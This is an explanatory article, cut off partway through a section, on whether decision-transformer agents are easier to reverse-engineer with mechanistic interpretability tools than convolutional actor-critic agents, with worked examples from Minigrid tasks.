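# Are transformer sequence-model agents easier to reverse-engineer than actor-critic networks?

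## The two kinds of agent and what it means to reverse-engineer one

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out, from their weights and internal activity, how they turn inputs into outputs. Most of its recent tools were developed for language models. These are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of pieces. A smaller literature applies the same tools to agents, networks that act in a game, a simulated world or a robot. Since 2023, some researchers have suspected that one kind of agent, a transformer that processes the history of a game much as a language model processes a sentence, is easier to reverse-engineer than the actor-critic networks usual in reinforcement learning.

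Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal as maximizing the return, g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. In online training the agent learns from its own actions, so its data change as it improves. Offline training uses a fixed set of recorded episodes, and the learner never interacts with the environment.

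The Memory task from Minigrid, a collection of simple gridworlds, can illustrate both designs. The agent starts next to a ball or a key. It walks down a corridor, finds a ball on one side and a key on the other, and earns a reward for going to the object that matches the first. It sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares, so the first object is out of view by the time it has to choose. Each observation is a 7 × 7 × 20 array of zeros and ones, and the twenty entries for each square encode which object is there, its colour and its state (for instance, whether a door is open). The agent has seven actions, but only left, right and forward are useful in this task.

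### One step through an actor-critic network

An actor-critic network has a body and two outputs. The body usually begins with convolutional layers. Each layer applies a set of small detectors at every position in the grid or image, and the map that one detector produces is called a channel. Detectors in later layers take earlier channels as input.

Suppose the agent is on its starting square with a key beside it. The array passes through the convolutional layers, and some combination of channels responds to the key. Since the key will soon be out of sight, the body also needs a recurrent part, which updates a vector at every step and carries it to the next. An agent that sees everything it needs, such as one that views a whole maze from above, can do without this part. The policy output computes seven scores, called logits, from the body's final vector, and a softmax converts them into probabilities.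 Forward should get nearly all the probability. The value output computes a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come.

During training, the algorithm uses the value output to judge actions. After a batch of episodes, it compares the rewards that followed each action with the value the network had predicted. It makes the action more likely if the rewards were higher than predicted and less likely if they were lower. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common algorithm among the agents whose internals researchers have studied, also limits how far one update can shift the policy. The trained agent can act without the value output, but researchers can still inspect it as a running estimate of future reward.

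### The same step through a decision transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) recasts reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. Its network reads an episode as a repeating series of return-to-go, observation and action, and predicts the next action. The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end of the episode, rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T. Nobody can know this sum while the episode is running, but it is easy to calculate from a recording and add as a label.

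Each item in the series is one token, which occupies a single position in the transformer's input. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one; in other agents, it may be a board square or a piece of an image. For the Memory task, Bloom (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, used simple methods to turn each item into a vector. The return-to-go is a single number that scales a learned vector. A learned matrix converts the observation's 980 zeros and ones into a vector. The vectors for past actions come from a look-up table, as those for words do in a language model.

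These vectors start the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. The components are attention heads and feed-forward layers, or MLPs. An attention head moves information between positions. Its query and key weights determine which earlier token it reads, and its value and output weights separately determine what it copies from that token and adds to the current position. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the newest observation token into seven action scores. On the starting square, forward should again score highest. Four steps later, at the junction, the transformer doesn't need a recurrent vector to recall the key, because the first observation is still in its input and an attention head can copy the necessary information from there.

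Training adjusts the network's weights to make the actions in recorded episodes more probable, without value estimates or exploration. At run time the user sets the return-to-go, using a value near 1 to request the actions of a successful episode and 0 to request those of a failed one. If a reward arrives partway through, the user subtracts it from the return-to-go. Decision transformers belong to a wider family, the sequence-model agents, which choose actions by predicting the next item in a sequence. Some of the others omit the return-to-go and only imitate the recorded actions.

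### The instruments

Some methods read a network without disturbing it. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to recover a chosen concept, such as "the first object was a key", from the activations. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The logit lens passes intermediate activations through the output layer to see which action the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. Direct logit attribution splits a final score into the amount each component added through the residual stream.

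A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. They do not need to choose a concept in advance, but they have much more output to read. Anthropic noted in 2026 that even a short transcript from a language model can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them irrelevant to safety.

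Other methods intervene on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, to show what depends on it. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network once with a key as the first object and once with a ball, copies one activation from the key run into the ball run, and measures how far the output moves back toward that of the key run. Bloom scored this as (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt), where each term is the difference between two action scores, "clean" is the run that supplied the activation and "corrupt" is the run that received it. A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the difference between the clean and corrupt runs, and 1 means it restored all of it.

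### How much counts as an explanation

People say that they "understand" a network on very different grounds. Four levels of explanation are worth keeping apart, and the Memory task can illustrate all of them:

1. Researchers locate a representation. A probe, for example, reads "key" or "ball" from the activations at the junction.
2. They control behaviour by editing that representation. Overwriting "key" with "ball" sends the agent to the other object.
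3. They explain the weights that compute it: which head fetches the object's identity, and how later weights combine it with the layout of the junction to give "left" or "right".
4. They explain the whole network, with no behaviour left over that depends on parts nobody has examined.

Researchers can steer an agent with a vector without knowing how the weights produce it, so they can reach the second level without reaching the third. The third level is also not necessarily harder to reach, since tracing the weights behind one behavior of a network with two attention heads may be easier than finding a working control in a network with fifteen layers.

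"Easier" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that reverse-engineering takes less effort, that the same effort reaches a deeper level, or that the conclusions have survived harder tests. A decision transformer may be quicker to study for software reasons alone, because TransformerLens, a library for storing and editing activations, works unmodified on GPT-type language models but needs some adapting for anything else. How well the conclusions have been tested is a separate matter, because a network that readily yields appealing pictures is also easy to misinterpret. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom (2023) called the evidence from a first, very small model a proof of concept and not rigorous.

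### Where the claim comes from

That post, which grew out of a training-course project that Paul Colognese had suggested, started the discussion. Bloom argued for studying decision transformers mostly because of their relevance to language models. Both are transformers that learn by predicting the next token, but decision transformers are far smaller and pursue goals that an observer can check, like fetching a key. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) repeated the argument and compared the return-to-go to an instruction in a prompt. These arguments show why reverse-engineering such agents might be useful elsewhere, but not that it is easier than reverse-engineering other agents.

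In the comments under the first post, Bloom asked about the pros and cons of studying decision transformers rather than actor-critics. Alex Turner replied, who was then supervising Team Shard, a group of trainee alignment researchers working on a convolutional agent that solves mazes. Turner called the agent's architecture, a 2018 design named Impala, "mech-int-ungodly" and complained of having "no linearity from decomposing an ongoing residual stream into head-contributions". Bloom told another commenter that convolutional networks were probably harder to work with, but had not yet worked on them.

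Turner's complaint needs qualifying, because the Impala network does have residual connections, which add a block's input back to its output. But these connections span only short stretches, separated by further convolutions and pooling steps that shrink the image, so no single running sum extends from the input to the action scores. A transformer does have such a sum, though "linearity" is too strong a word for it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note from Columbia University, points out that the components' outputs add up but the network as a whole remains nonlinear, because each later component applies a nonlinear function to the sum so far. The maze agent therefore lacks end-to-end additivity, which is a narrower property than linearity but still useful.

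Neel Nanda (2023) made a more general form of the claim in *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems. Nanda, whose field is language models, guessed that a small transformer might be the easiest reinforcement-learning agent to interpret, because sequences suit discrete logic better than convolutions do and attention makes the flow of information visible. Nanda called the guess "weakly held" and raised the objection that a small model may cram more concepts into the same dimensions, which would make it harder to read than a large one. In Nanda's experience, small language models had been easier to interpret than large ones, but small image models had been harder.

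### What varies along with the architecture

So the claim began as a researcher's complaint and an expert's hunch. It is hard to test because the agents people compare, such as the maze agent and Bloom's Memory agent, differ in much more than architecture. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner et al., 2023) gives the size of the maze agent.

| | Maze-solving actor-critic | Memory-task decision transformer |
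|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 15 convolutional layers, no memory | 3 transformer layers, 26 tokens of context |
| Training | online, with PPO | offline, on another agent's recordings |
| Input | 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze | return-to-go, coded 7 × 7 grid, past actions |
| Size | 3.5 million parameters | over 1 million parameters |
| Variety of levels | many different mazes | four versions of one corridor |

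Any row could account for a difference in how far the analysis gets. Input format is an obvious candidate, because the maze agent has to find walls in pixels before it can do anything else, whereas the Memory agent receives each object separately and already identified. A convolutional network given the same coded grid would not have to do that work either.

Training method is a less obvious difference but possibly as important. Nanda suspected that online reinforcement learning leaves "vestigial organs" in a network, circuits that were useful early in training but have since become obsolete. He suggested training a second network to copy the finished agent's outputs and reverse-engineering the copy, which might be cleaner. A decision transformer is already close to such a copy. Bloom's Memory agent was trained on recordings of a convolutional recurrent actor-critic that had been trained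 with PPO. If the transformer proves cleaner than the actor-critic, that may be due entirely to imitation rather than to attention heads.

For the first decision transformer, Bloom removed normalisation steps that complicate the analysis and tuned the training to favour an interpretable result, whereas Turner's group used a network that others had trained for a different purpose.

These factors can in principle be separated. Siebenborn, Belousov and colleagues (2022), in *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, had already asked which part of the decision transformer is responsible for its performance, and the same question applies to how easy it is to interpret. The documentation of Bloom's software covers both decision transformers and transformers trained online with PPO, and comparing the two would hold the architecture fixed. Bloom tried to train an online transformer to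 generate the Memory recordings, but lost some time on it and went back to the convolutional recurrent agent.

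## Why a token sequence should help, tool by tool

When studying the maze agent, Turner lacked direct logit attribution, which needs a single running sum that ends in the action scores. The fuller argument for sequence-model agents adds that researchers can see which earlier tokens each attention head reads and can swap an episode's tokens one at a time. Each part of this argument is partly right, but the argument omits an advantage of convolutional networks.

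### Splitting an action score into a sum

The derivation starts from the additive view of the residual stream that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out for language models. At a decision transformer's newest observation token, the final vector r is the embedding e plus the output of each attention head h and each MLP m:

r = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

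The output layer holds one vector w for each action, and the action's score is the dot product r · w. Writing d for w(left) − w(right), the gap between two scores is

score(left) − score(right) = r · d = e · d + h₁ · d + h₂ · d + … + m₁ · d + m₂ · d + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the preference for left. It is better to split the gap than a single score because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output. A single score therefore has no absolute meaning, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

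In an example with invented numbers, an agent in the Memory task started beside a key and now stands at the junction, with the matching key on the left. Its stream has only two numbers per token. The action vectors are w(left) = (2, 0) and w(right) = (0, 1), so d = (2, −1).

| Component | Output | Added to left | Added to right | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation embedding | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
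| Early head | (1.0, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Later head | (−0.5, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| MLP | (1.0, −0.5) | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | (2.0, 0.5) | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Left's score is 3.5 higher than right's, which makes left about 33 times as probable. The embedding raises both scores equally, so it has no direct effect on the choice.

The logit lens gives the running total of the last column, which is 0 after the embedding, then 2.0, 1.0 and finally 3.5. Researchers have used it on a chess transformer. Because the later layers are nonlinear, a reading from halfway through is not necessarily the network's provisional choice, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the lens has to be justified by its results. The lens can't be used on most convolutional networks, because their intermediate layers have the wrong shape for the output layer.

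A researcher can split these terms further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, so for given attention weights, its contribution of 2.0 divides exactly among those tokens. An MLP's term divides among its neurons. In a one-layer transformer, a head reads the embeddings directly, so a researcher can trace its contribution back to individual squares of the observation.

All of these are direct contributions, though. If the early head fetches the first object's identity and the MLP combines it with the junction's layout, much of that head's importance is counted in the MLP's 2.5.

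### What layer normalisation does to the sum

Most transformers also normalise the stream before the output layer, mainly by dividing it by a measure of its size. That divisor depends on every component.

In the example, suppose the divisor is the root mean square of the stream's two numbers. For (2.0, 0.5) it is 1.46, which shrinks the gap from 3.5 to 2.40. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor fixed, so it attributes 2.0 / 1.46 = 1.37 of the gap to the early head. But if a researcher removes the head's output, the stream becomes (1.0, 0.5) and the recalculated divisor is 0.79. The gap is then 1.5 / 0.79 = 1.90, so the head's true direct effect is 2.40 − 1.90 = 0.50.

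The problem is smaller in real models than in two-number streams, but it is still large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for every attention head of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. On average, direct logit attribution missed the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's typical size. When they removed the normalisation by fine-tuning the model in stages, the error fell to zero and predictions became only slightly worse. Someone training a small agent can leave normalisation out from the start, and the 2023 obstacle-avoiding agent has none.

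### The same attempt on a convolutional policy

A convolutional actor-critic often ends in a fully connected layer with a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear policy output follows. If x is the list of all channel activations at all positions,

h = ReLU(W₁x + b), scores = W₂h.

The gap between two action scores is again an exact sum, this time over the hidden units in h. Any network with a linear output layer has a sum like this. But these hidden units are all in one layer, whereas the terms in a transformer's sum come from every layer. To find out what an earlier channel contributed, a researcher has to trace back through the ReLU, and there is no unique way to divide a ReLU's output among its inputs.

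Suppose one hidden unit receives 3 from a channel that detects a key and 1 from a channel that detects an opening, with a bias of −1. Its output is max(0, 3 + 1 − 1) = 3. There are several reasonable ways to credit the two channels:

| Method | Key | Opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each channel alone | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Add the key first, then the opening | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Add the opening first, then the key | 3 | 0 | 3 |
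| Average over the two orders | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Without the ReLU, every row would give 3 and 1. The ReLU makes the key's share depend on what else is already present, because some of the input goes to overcoming the bias.

The last row uses integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the gradient along the way. Here the unit is off for the first quarter of the path and on for the rest, so each channel is credited with three quarters of its input. The result depends on the path. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients assigns everything to x₁, while averaging over orders gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference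 for either result "somewhat subjective".

They did argue that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Others later found counterexamples to claims that the method is unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that within a class of attribution methods, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies each of four sets of axioms. So a researcher can get a unique share by first choosing which axioms it should satisfy.

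Transformers have the same difficulty inside their MLPs. If the early head and the embedding both feed one MLP neuron, there is no unique way to divide that neuron's output between them. But the residual stream confines this ambiguity to the inside of components and leaves the direct terms exact. That should help most in a shallow network, where there are fewer components between a head and the output.

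### Substitutes, and the trouble with residual connections

Researchers can apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the input. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* for a convolutional actor-critic that plays the video game CoinRun. They wrote the value estimate as F(a), where a is the layer's activations, and scaled a up from zero in ten steps. This assigned a contribution to every channel at every position, and the contributions added up to F(a) − F(0), up to numerical error. Unlike direct logit attribution, this method includes effects that pass through later layers, but its results depend on the choice of zero as the baseline.

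Linearising needs less computation. The researcher takes the gradient at the actual activations and treats the network as linear around that point. This goes wrong wherever the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the method attributes none of the rise to x. Transformers don't avoid this kind of error. Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the results of many activation patches at once. Baroni and colleagues expected it to become more accurate in GPT-2 Small without normalisation, but it didn't, which suggests that the error comes from the model's other nonlinearities.

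A researcher can also stop the analysis before the nonlinearity. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban and holds its plans in channels. The paper multiplies successive linear layers into single 9 × 9 kernels that run from the image's colours to a gate, one of the units that control the network's memory. It also splits the input to a gate into the amounts that different channels add. These sums are as exact as those in a transformer without normalisation, but they explain a gate rather than an action.

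Residual connections alone do not make a convolutional network as convenient to analyse as a transformer. Elhage and colleagues note that even ResNets, the image networks most similar to transformers in this respect, apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream or whenever a layer reads from it. The most convenient architecture evidently depends on the tool, since Hilton and colleagues removed the residual connections from the Impala design, hoping to make the agent more interpretable by forcing all information through every layer. They thought that cutting the convolutional layers from twelve to five had helped most, because it concentrated the recognisable object detectors in one layer.

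### Attention maps

At the junction, each attention head gives every token in its context a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.9 on the first observation suggests that the head is retrieving the key. A recurrent agent's memory vector has no comparable list of the steps that contributed to it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) contrasts attention's "explicit token-to-token maps" with "opaque recurrent states".

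Some recurrent layers are less opaque than that. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer for long sequences, updates its state linearly once the input has set the coefficients. Ali and colleagues, in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), rewrote this computation as a form of attention. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) gives the output at step t as

yₜ = Σ Cₜ (Āₜ Āₜ₋₁ … Āₛ₊₁) B̄ₛ xₛ, summed over all steps s up to t,

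so the product in front of xₛ plays the part of an attention weight. The memory in the Sokoban player does not reduce so neatly, because its gates depend on its own previous state.

Even a real attention map is weak evidence of cause. It doesn't show the size of the vectors the head copies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. In deeper layers, the residual stream at a token may also contain information that earlier heads copied from other tokens, so a head that attends to the fifth observation may be retrieving information about the first.

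The weights may not be unique either. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from a trained model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged, and they often found very different ones. In an agent, if the key is in view for two steps and both tokens supply the same vector, shifting weight from one token to the other changes the attention map but not the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a partial remedy by removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and keeping the rest, which is unique.

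In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the original criticism. On some of the datasets, a model with frozen attention weights did as well as one that had learned them. They argued that when a task makes so little use of attention, the existence of alternative weights does not count against attention as an explanation. This is a reason not to dismiss all attention maps, but it doesn't make any particular map reliable. Kadem and Zheng recount experiments in which removing heads with high average attention weights hardly changed performance. For an agent, then, the map is a good way to choose which head to test.

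### Patching, and components that compensate

Activation patching works in any network because it requires neither a running sum nor attention, but tokens make it easier to decide what to swap. Each component's output at each token is a separate vector, and two episodes that differ only in the first object line up token by token. In a convolutional network, the obvious unit is a channel at a position, which lines up only if the relevant objects occupy the same squares in both runs. A recurrent state is easy to swap whole, but to swap part of it, researchers must first find smaller units inside it.

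The residual stream also allows a more precise intervention, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as path patching. Because the MLP's input is a sum, a researcher can replace the early head's contribution to that input and leave the head's direct path to the output unchanged. In the worked example, this would separate the head's own 2.0 from its influence on the MLP's 2.5. Researchers can intervene in a similar way between neighbouring convolutional layers, whose inputs are sums over channels, but the early layers there have no direct path to the action scores.

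Patching also checks direct logit attribution, which can give a head credit for an effect that a later head cancels. In the worked example, the later head's output is the early head's multiplied by −½. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a more extreme case in a four-layer language model, where six of the eight heads in one layer together erased about 91% of what an early head had written. On a sentence about the top and bottom of a cupboard, attribution gave the early head a score favouring "bottom". The score stayed about the same when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, so it didn't depend on the cupboard sentence. The attributions still summed correctly, but the early head's score was misleading without the terms that offset it.

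Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another compensated. Rushing and Nanda studied the effect for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up 0.3. Many heads behaved like this in Pythia-1B, a language model they tested on a million tokens. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

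Perhaps 30% of this repair came from layer normalisation alone. The same mechanism appears in the worked example, where removing the early head caused a drop of 0.50 instead of the expected 1.37, because the divisor shrank and enlarged everything that remained. Both problems should be smaller in a decision transformer with one layer and no normalisation, since only an MLP comes after its heads. That is an inference from the architecture, as the measurements all come from language models.

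### Readable channels and hidden directions

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders need only a collection of activations, so they work on either kind of agent. Convolutional agents may need them less. A ReLU acts on each channel separately, so mixing the channels before it would change the result. This makes training somewhat more likely to put one recognisable feature in one channel. A transformer's residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that writes to it or reads from it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A feature is therefore usually a direction that mixes many of the stream's numbers, and researchers have to search for it.

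Some directions are available without further work. The output layer gives d for every pair of actions, and the embedding gives a direction for each coded property of each square. Anything the network computes in between, such as "the first object was a key and the key is now on the left", does not come with a ready-made direction.

Single channels have proved fairly readable. When Hilton and colleagues reduced a layer's activations to a small number of directions, most of these lay close to individual channels. Taufeeque and colleagues could label all but 21 of the 96 channels in their network's hidden state. Because a channel applies the same detector at every position, a researcher can also lay its activations over the picture or board and see where it responds. However, a feature can respond to different things in different places. One feature in the CoinRun agent responded to coins,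 but in the top left corner, where the game displays the agent's speed, it responded to fast movement to the right.

The preferred axes come from the nonlinearity, not from convolution itself. The Sokoban player's first two convolutional layers have no nonlinearity, so their individual channels have no special status, and Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the layers out before examining them. A transformer's MLP neurons do have preferred axes, but they have not been easy to interpret. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLPs than with attention heads.

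Whether a transformer keeps the spatial layout depends on how its designer defines a token. Bloom's Memory agent compresses its whole 7 by 7 view into one token, so its residual stream has no separate position for each square on which to draw a map. Some chess transformers keep these positions by using one token per board square.

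## A one-layer decision transformer that avoids obstacles

Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese were the first to test the argument, in early 2023. For *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom trained a one-layer decision transformer on a small gridworld and traced some of its behaviour to particular weights. Few agents' weights have been explained in this much detail, but the sequence of tokens did little to make this possible, because the network chooses each action from only two tokens.

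### The task and the recordings

The environment is another of the Minigrid tasks. The agent has to cross an empty room to a green goal square, always in the same corner, while blue balls move around at random. It can turn left, turn right or go forward. Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the official description of the task, sets a penalty of −1 for hitting a ball, which also ends the episode. In Bloom's account, walking into a wall has the same result. Running out of time earns 0, and reaching the goal earns

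1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed).

A successful episode therefore earns between 0.1 and 1, and a return of 0.9 means the agent arrived in a ninth of the time allowed.

Bloom trained an agent with PPO until it solved the task well, and saved the episodes it produced during training. This was quicker than sampling from several agents of known quality, but less clean. The episodes include both failures and successes, but none had a return between −1 and 0, and few had a low positive return.

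According to the documentation of *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, the project's PPO agent responded only to the latest time step. A network that imitates such an agent gains little from access to earlier time steps.

### A model built to be analysed

Bloom trained transformers with zero, one or two layers, two or four heads, widths of 32, 64 or 128, and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The model that performed well most reliably had one layer, two heads, a width of 128 and a context of one time step.

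Because the network predicts the action at the observation token, each head has only the return-to-go and the observation to read. If it gives the observation a weight of a, the return-to-go gets 1 − a, and the head's output is

a × (what it copies from the observation) + (1 − a) × (what it copies from the return-to-go).

An ordinary feed-forward network with a gate could compute the same thing. The study tests direct logit attribution and the reading of a head's weights. It can't test the other supposed advantages of a token sequence, such as following a head's attention back through an episode, because the model's input contains no earlier steps.

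Bloom also changed the standard design to make the model easier to analyse. The original decision transformer used a tanh function, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, when encoding its inputs. Bloom removed this function and every layer normalisation. Bloom then kept training the model long after the loss had stopped falling meaningfully, so that weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, would favour a general rule over memorised cases. Bloom saw some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable.

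Minigrid gives each square a number for the state of a door. This room has no doors, so these inputs are always zero, and weight decay shrank their weights to around 10⁻³⁸.

How much such simplifications reduce performance depends on the model. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 models, the loss on one filtered set of texts rose by only 0.03 to 0.1, but further fine-tuning did not close the gap. They expected training without normalisation from the start to work only for small language models. Bloom had difficulty making these simplifications at three layers. The later Memory agent has normalisation and a smooth nonlinearity called GeLU, and in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* Bloom commented, "I wish I didn't need GeLU or LayerNorm."

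Researchers can simplify an actor-critic for the same purpose. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, rebuilt a reduced version of the Impala network without ReLUs in its convolutional and fully connected layers. Where an ordinary channel applies one filter u to a patch x of the image and keeps the result if it is positive, theirs applies two filters and multiplies the results:

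(u · x)(v · x) = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)².

An eigendecomposition gives the right-hand side, rewriting the product as a sum of squared responses to new filters f, each with a strength λ. Anyone can calculate it from the weights without running the agent. When trained with PPO on four video games, the rebuilt network did about as well as the version with ReLUs.

The method has so far produced less insight than the algebra might suggest. On a maze task, the agent still solved nearly every maze when the researchers kept just one such direction per action in the last fully connected layer. Keeping two filters per channel in the convolutional layers fully restored performance, but the equation shows that a channel has at most two, so this test removed nothing. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals nothing finer. Their network and Bloom's transformer were both designed to be easier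 to analyze, so comparing them is still fairer than comparing Bloom's transformer with an unmodified Impala.

### What the heads and the feed-forward layer do

Before analyzing the model's internals, Bloom ran 500 episodes at each starting return-to-go to check that the model responded to it. At −1, the agent walked into an obstacle and avoided the goal. It seemed to avoid walls too, although hitting one would also have earned −1. At 0, it avoided all three and survived until time ran out. At 0.9, it avoided walls and obstacles and entered the goal.

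At intermediate values, the agent follows the return-to-go poorly. When set to 0.3, it tended to earn closer to 0.8. A reward of 0.3 means reaching the goal in 78% of the allowed time, while 0.8 means reaching it in 22%. Bloom first attributed this to the random obstacles, which make it hard to arrive on a particular step. Turner objected in the comments that the randomness should average out over many episodes. Bloom accepted that this might hold with unlimited data, and pointed instead to the shortage of slow successes in the recordings and the small training penalty for arriving at the wrong time.

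Bloom then ablated each component, using its average output; zeros gave similar results. The post gives one example for each component, with the probability that the agent goes forward:

| Component removed | Directly ahead | Return-to-go | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | goal, approached from above | −1 | about 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | obstacle | 0.9 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | goal, approached from the left | −1 | about 0 | 0.88 |

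Turner had expected different situations to trigger different behaviours, but was surprised that single components were so clearly responsible for them. Bloom was also surprised, and saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models.

The components divide the work less neatly than the table suggests. Removing either head also changed the MLP's contribution, because the MLP amplifies both heads. The jump to 0.90 therefore combines Head 1's direct effect with its indirect effect through the MLP. Goal avoidance is also split between two components. The goal is in a corner, so the agent can enter it from only two sides, and each component blocks one side. The network may have learned a separate rule for each side rather than a general rule for staying out of the goal.

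### An obstacle as three quarters of a goal

Minigrid describes each square of the agent's 7 by 7 view with three numbers, for the object, its colour and its state. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists the object codes as 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall, 6 for a ball and 8 for the goal, and the colour codes as 1 for green, 2 for blue and 5 for grey. These numbers are arbitrary labels, but Bloom fed them straight into a linear embedding, which multiplies each one by a weight. The object number for a ball, which served as the obstacle, therefore had three quarters of the effect of the number for the goal, which Bloom later called "really dumb".

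The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which gives every possible label its own entry, set to one or zero, as in the Memory agent's input. Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* includes a converter that turns a wall from (2, 5, 0) into twenty digits, three of them ones. The embedding can then learn separate weights for obstacles and goals. Bloom left this step out at first to simplify the analysis, since it increases the inputs from 147 to 980. Language models avoid the problem because their look-up tables hold a separate vector for each word.

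The consequences show up in the weights for the square directly ahead. The agent always occupies the same place in its own view, so this square always arrives through the same three inputs. Its object number has a weight of 0.27 towards going forward rather than right, and its colour number has a weight of −0.742. Bloom multiplied these by the codes:

| Directly ahead | Object | Colour | Push towards forward over right |
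|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

The embedding alone thus makes the agent strongly avoid walls, weakly seek the goal and barely respond to obstacles. Walls have the largest effect because their colour, grey, happens to have the highest code.

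Early versions of the model avoided obstacles but also avoided the goal. The object codes make this easy to understand, since the goal is coded as 8 and an obstacle as 6. If the network lowers the weight on the object code until an obstacle discourages moving forward, the goal discourages it proportionally more. Turner recalled weakly predicting this behaviour when reading about the codes. Bloom fixed it by showing the network the final steps of episodes more often during training, and thought that one-hot coding would have made this unnecessary.

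The codes allowed a correct embedding but made it awkward to learn. Let p be the weight on the object number and q the weight on the colour number. To discourage obstacles and encourage the goal, the embedding needs 6p + 2q < 0 and 8p + q > 0. With p at 0.27, any q between −2.16 and −0.81 satisfies both conditions, and the learned value of −0.742 falls just outside that range.

This arithmetic covers one square out of 49, and Bloom found many other weights large enough to affect the decision. Some of them probably respond to indirect cues. The walls always adjoin each other and the goal never moves or changes colour, so the input contains many clues to where things are besides the square ahead. Bloom thought this partly explained why some details remained unclear.

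Bloom later repeated the work with a better encoding and reported that the results were mostly similar, "if a little easier to interpret". The number codes therefore explain the odd arithmetic in the embedding, but probably not the main finding that particular components handle particular behaviours.

### How Head 1 prevents collisions

Since the embedding barely changes in response to an obstacle, another part of the model must stop the agent. The ablation suggested that this was Head 1. Bloom explained the head's role from its value and output weights and from its query and key weights, which in this model divide its attention between the return-to-go and the observation.

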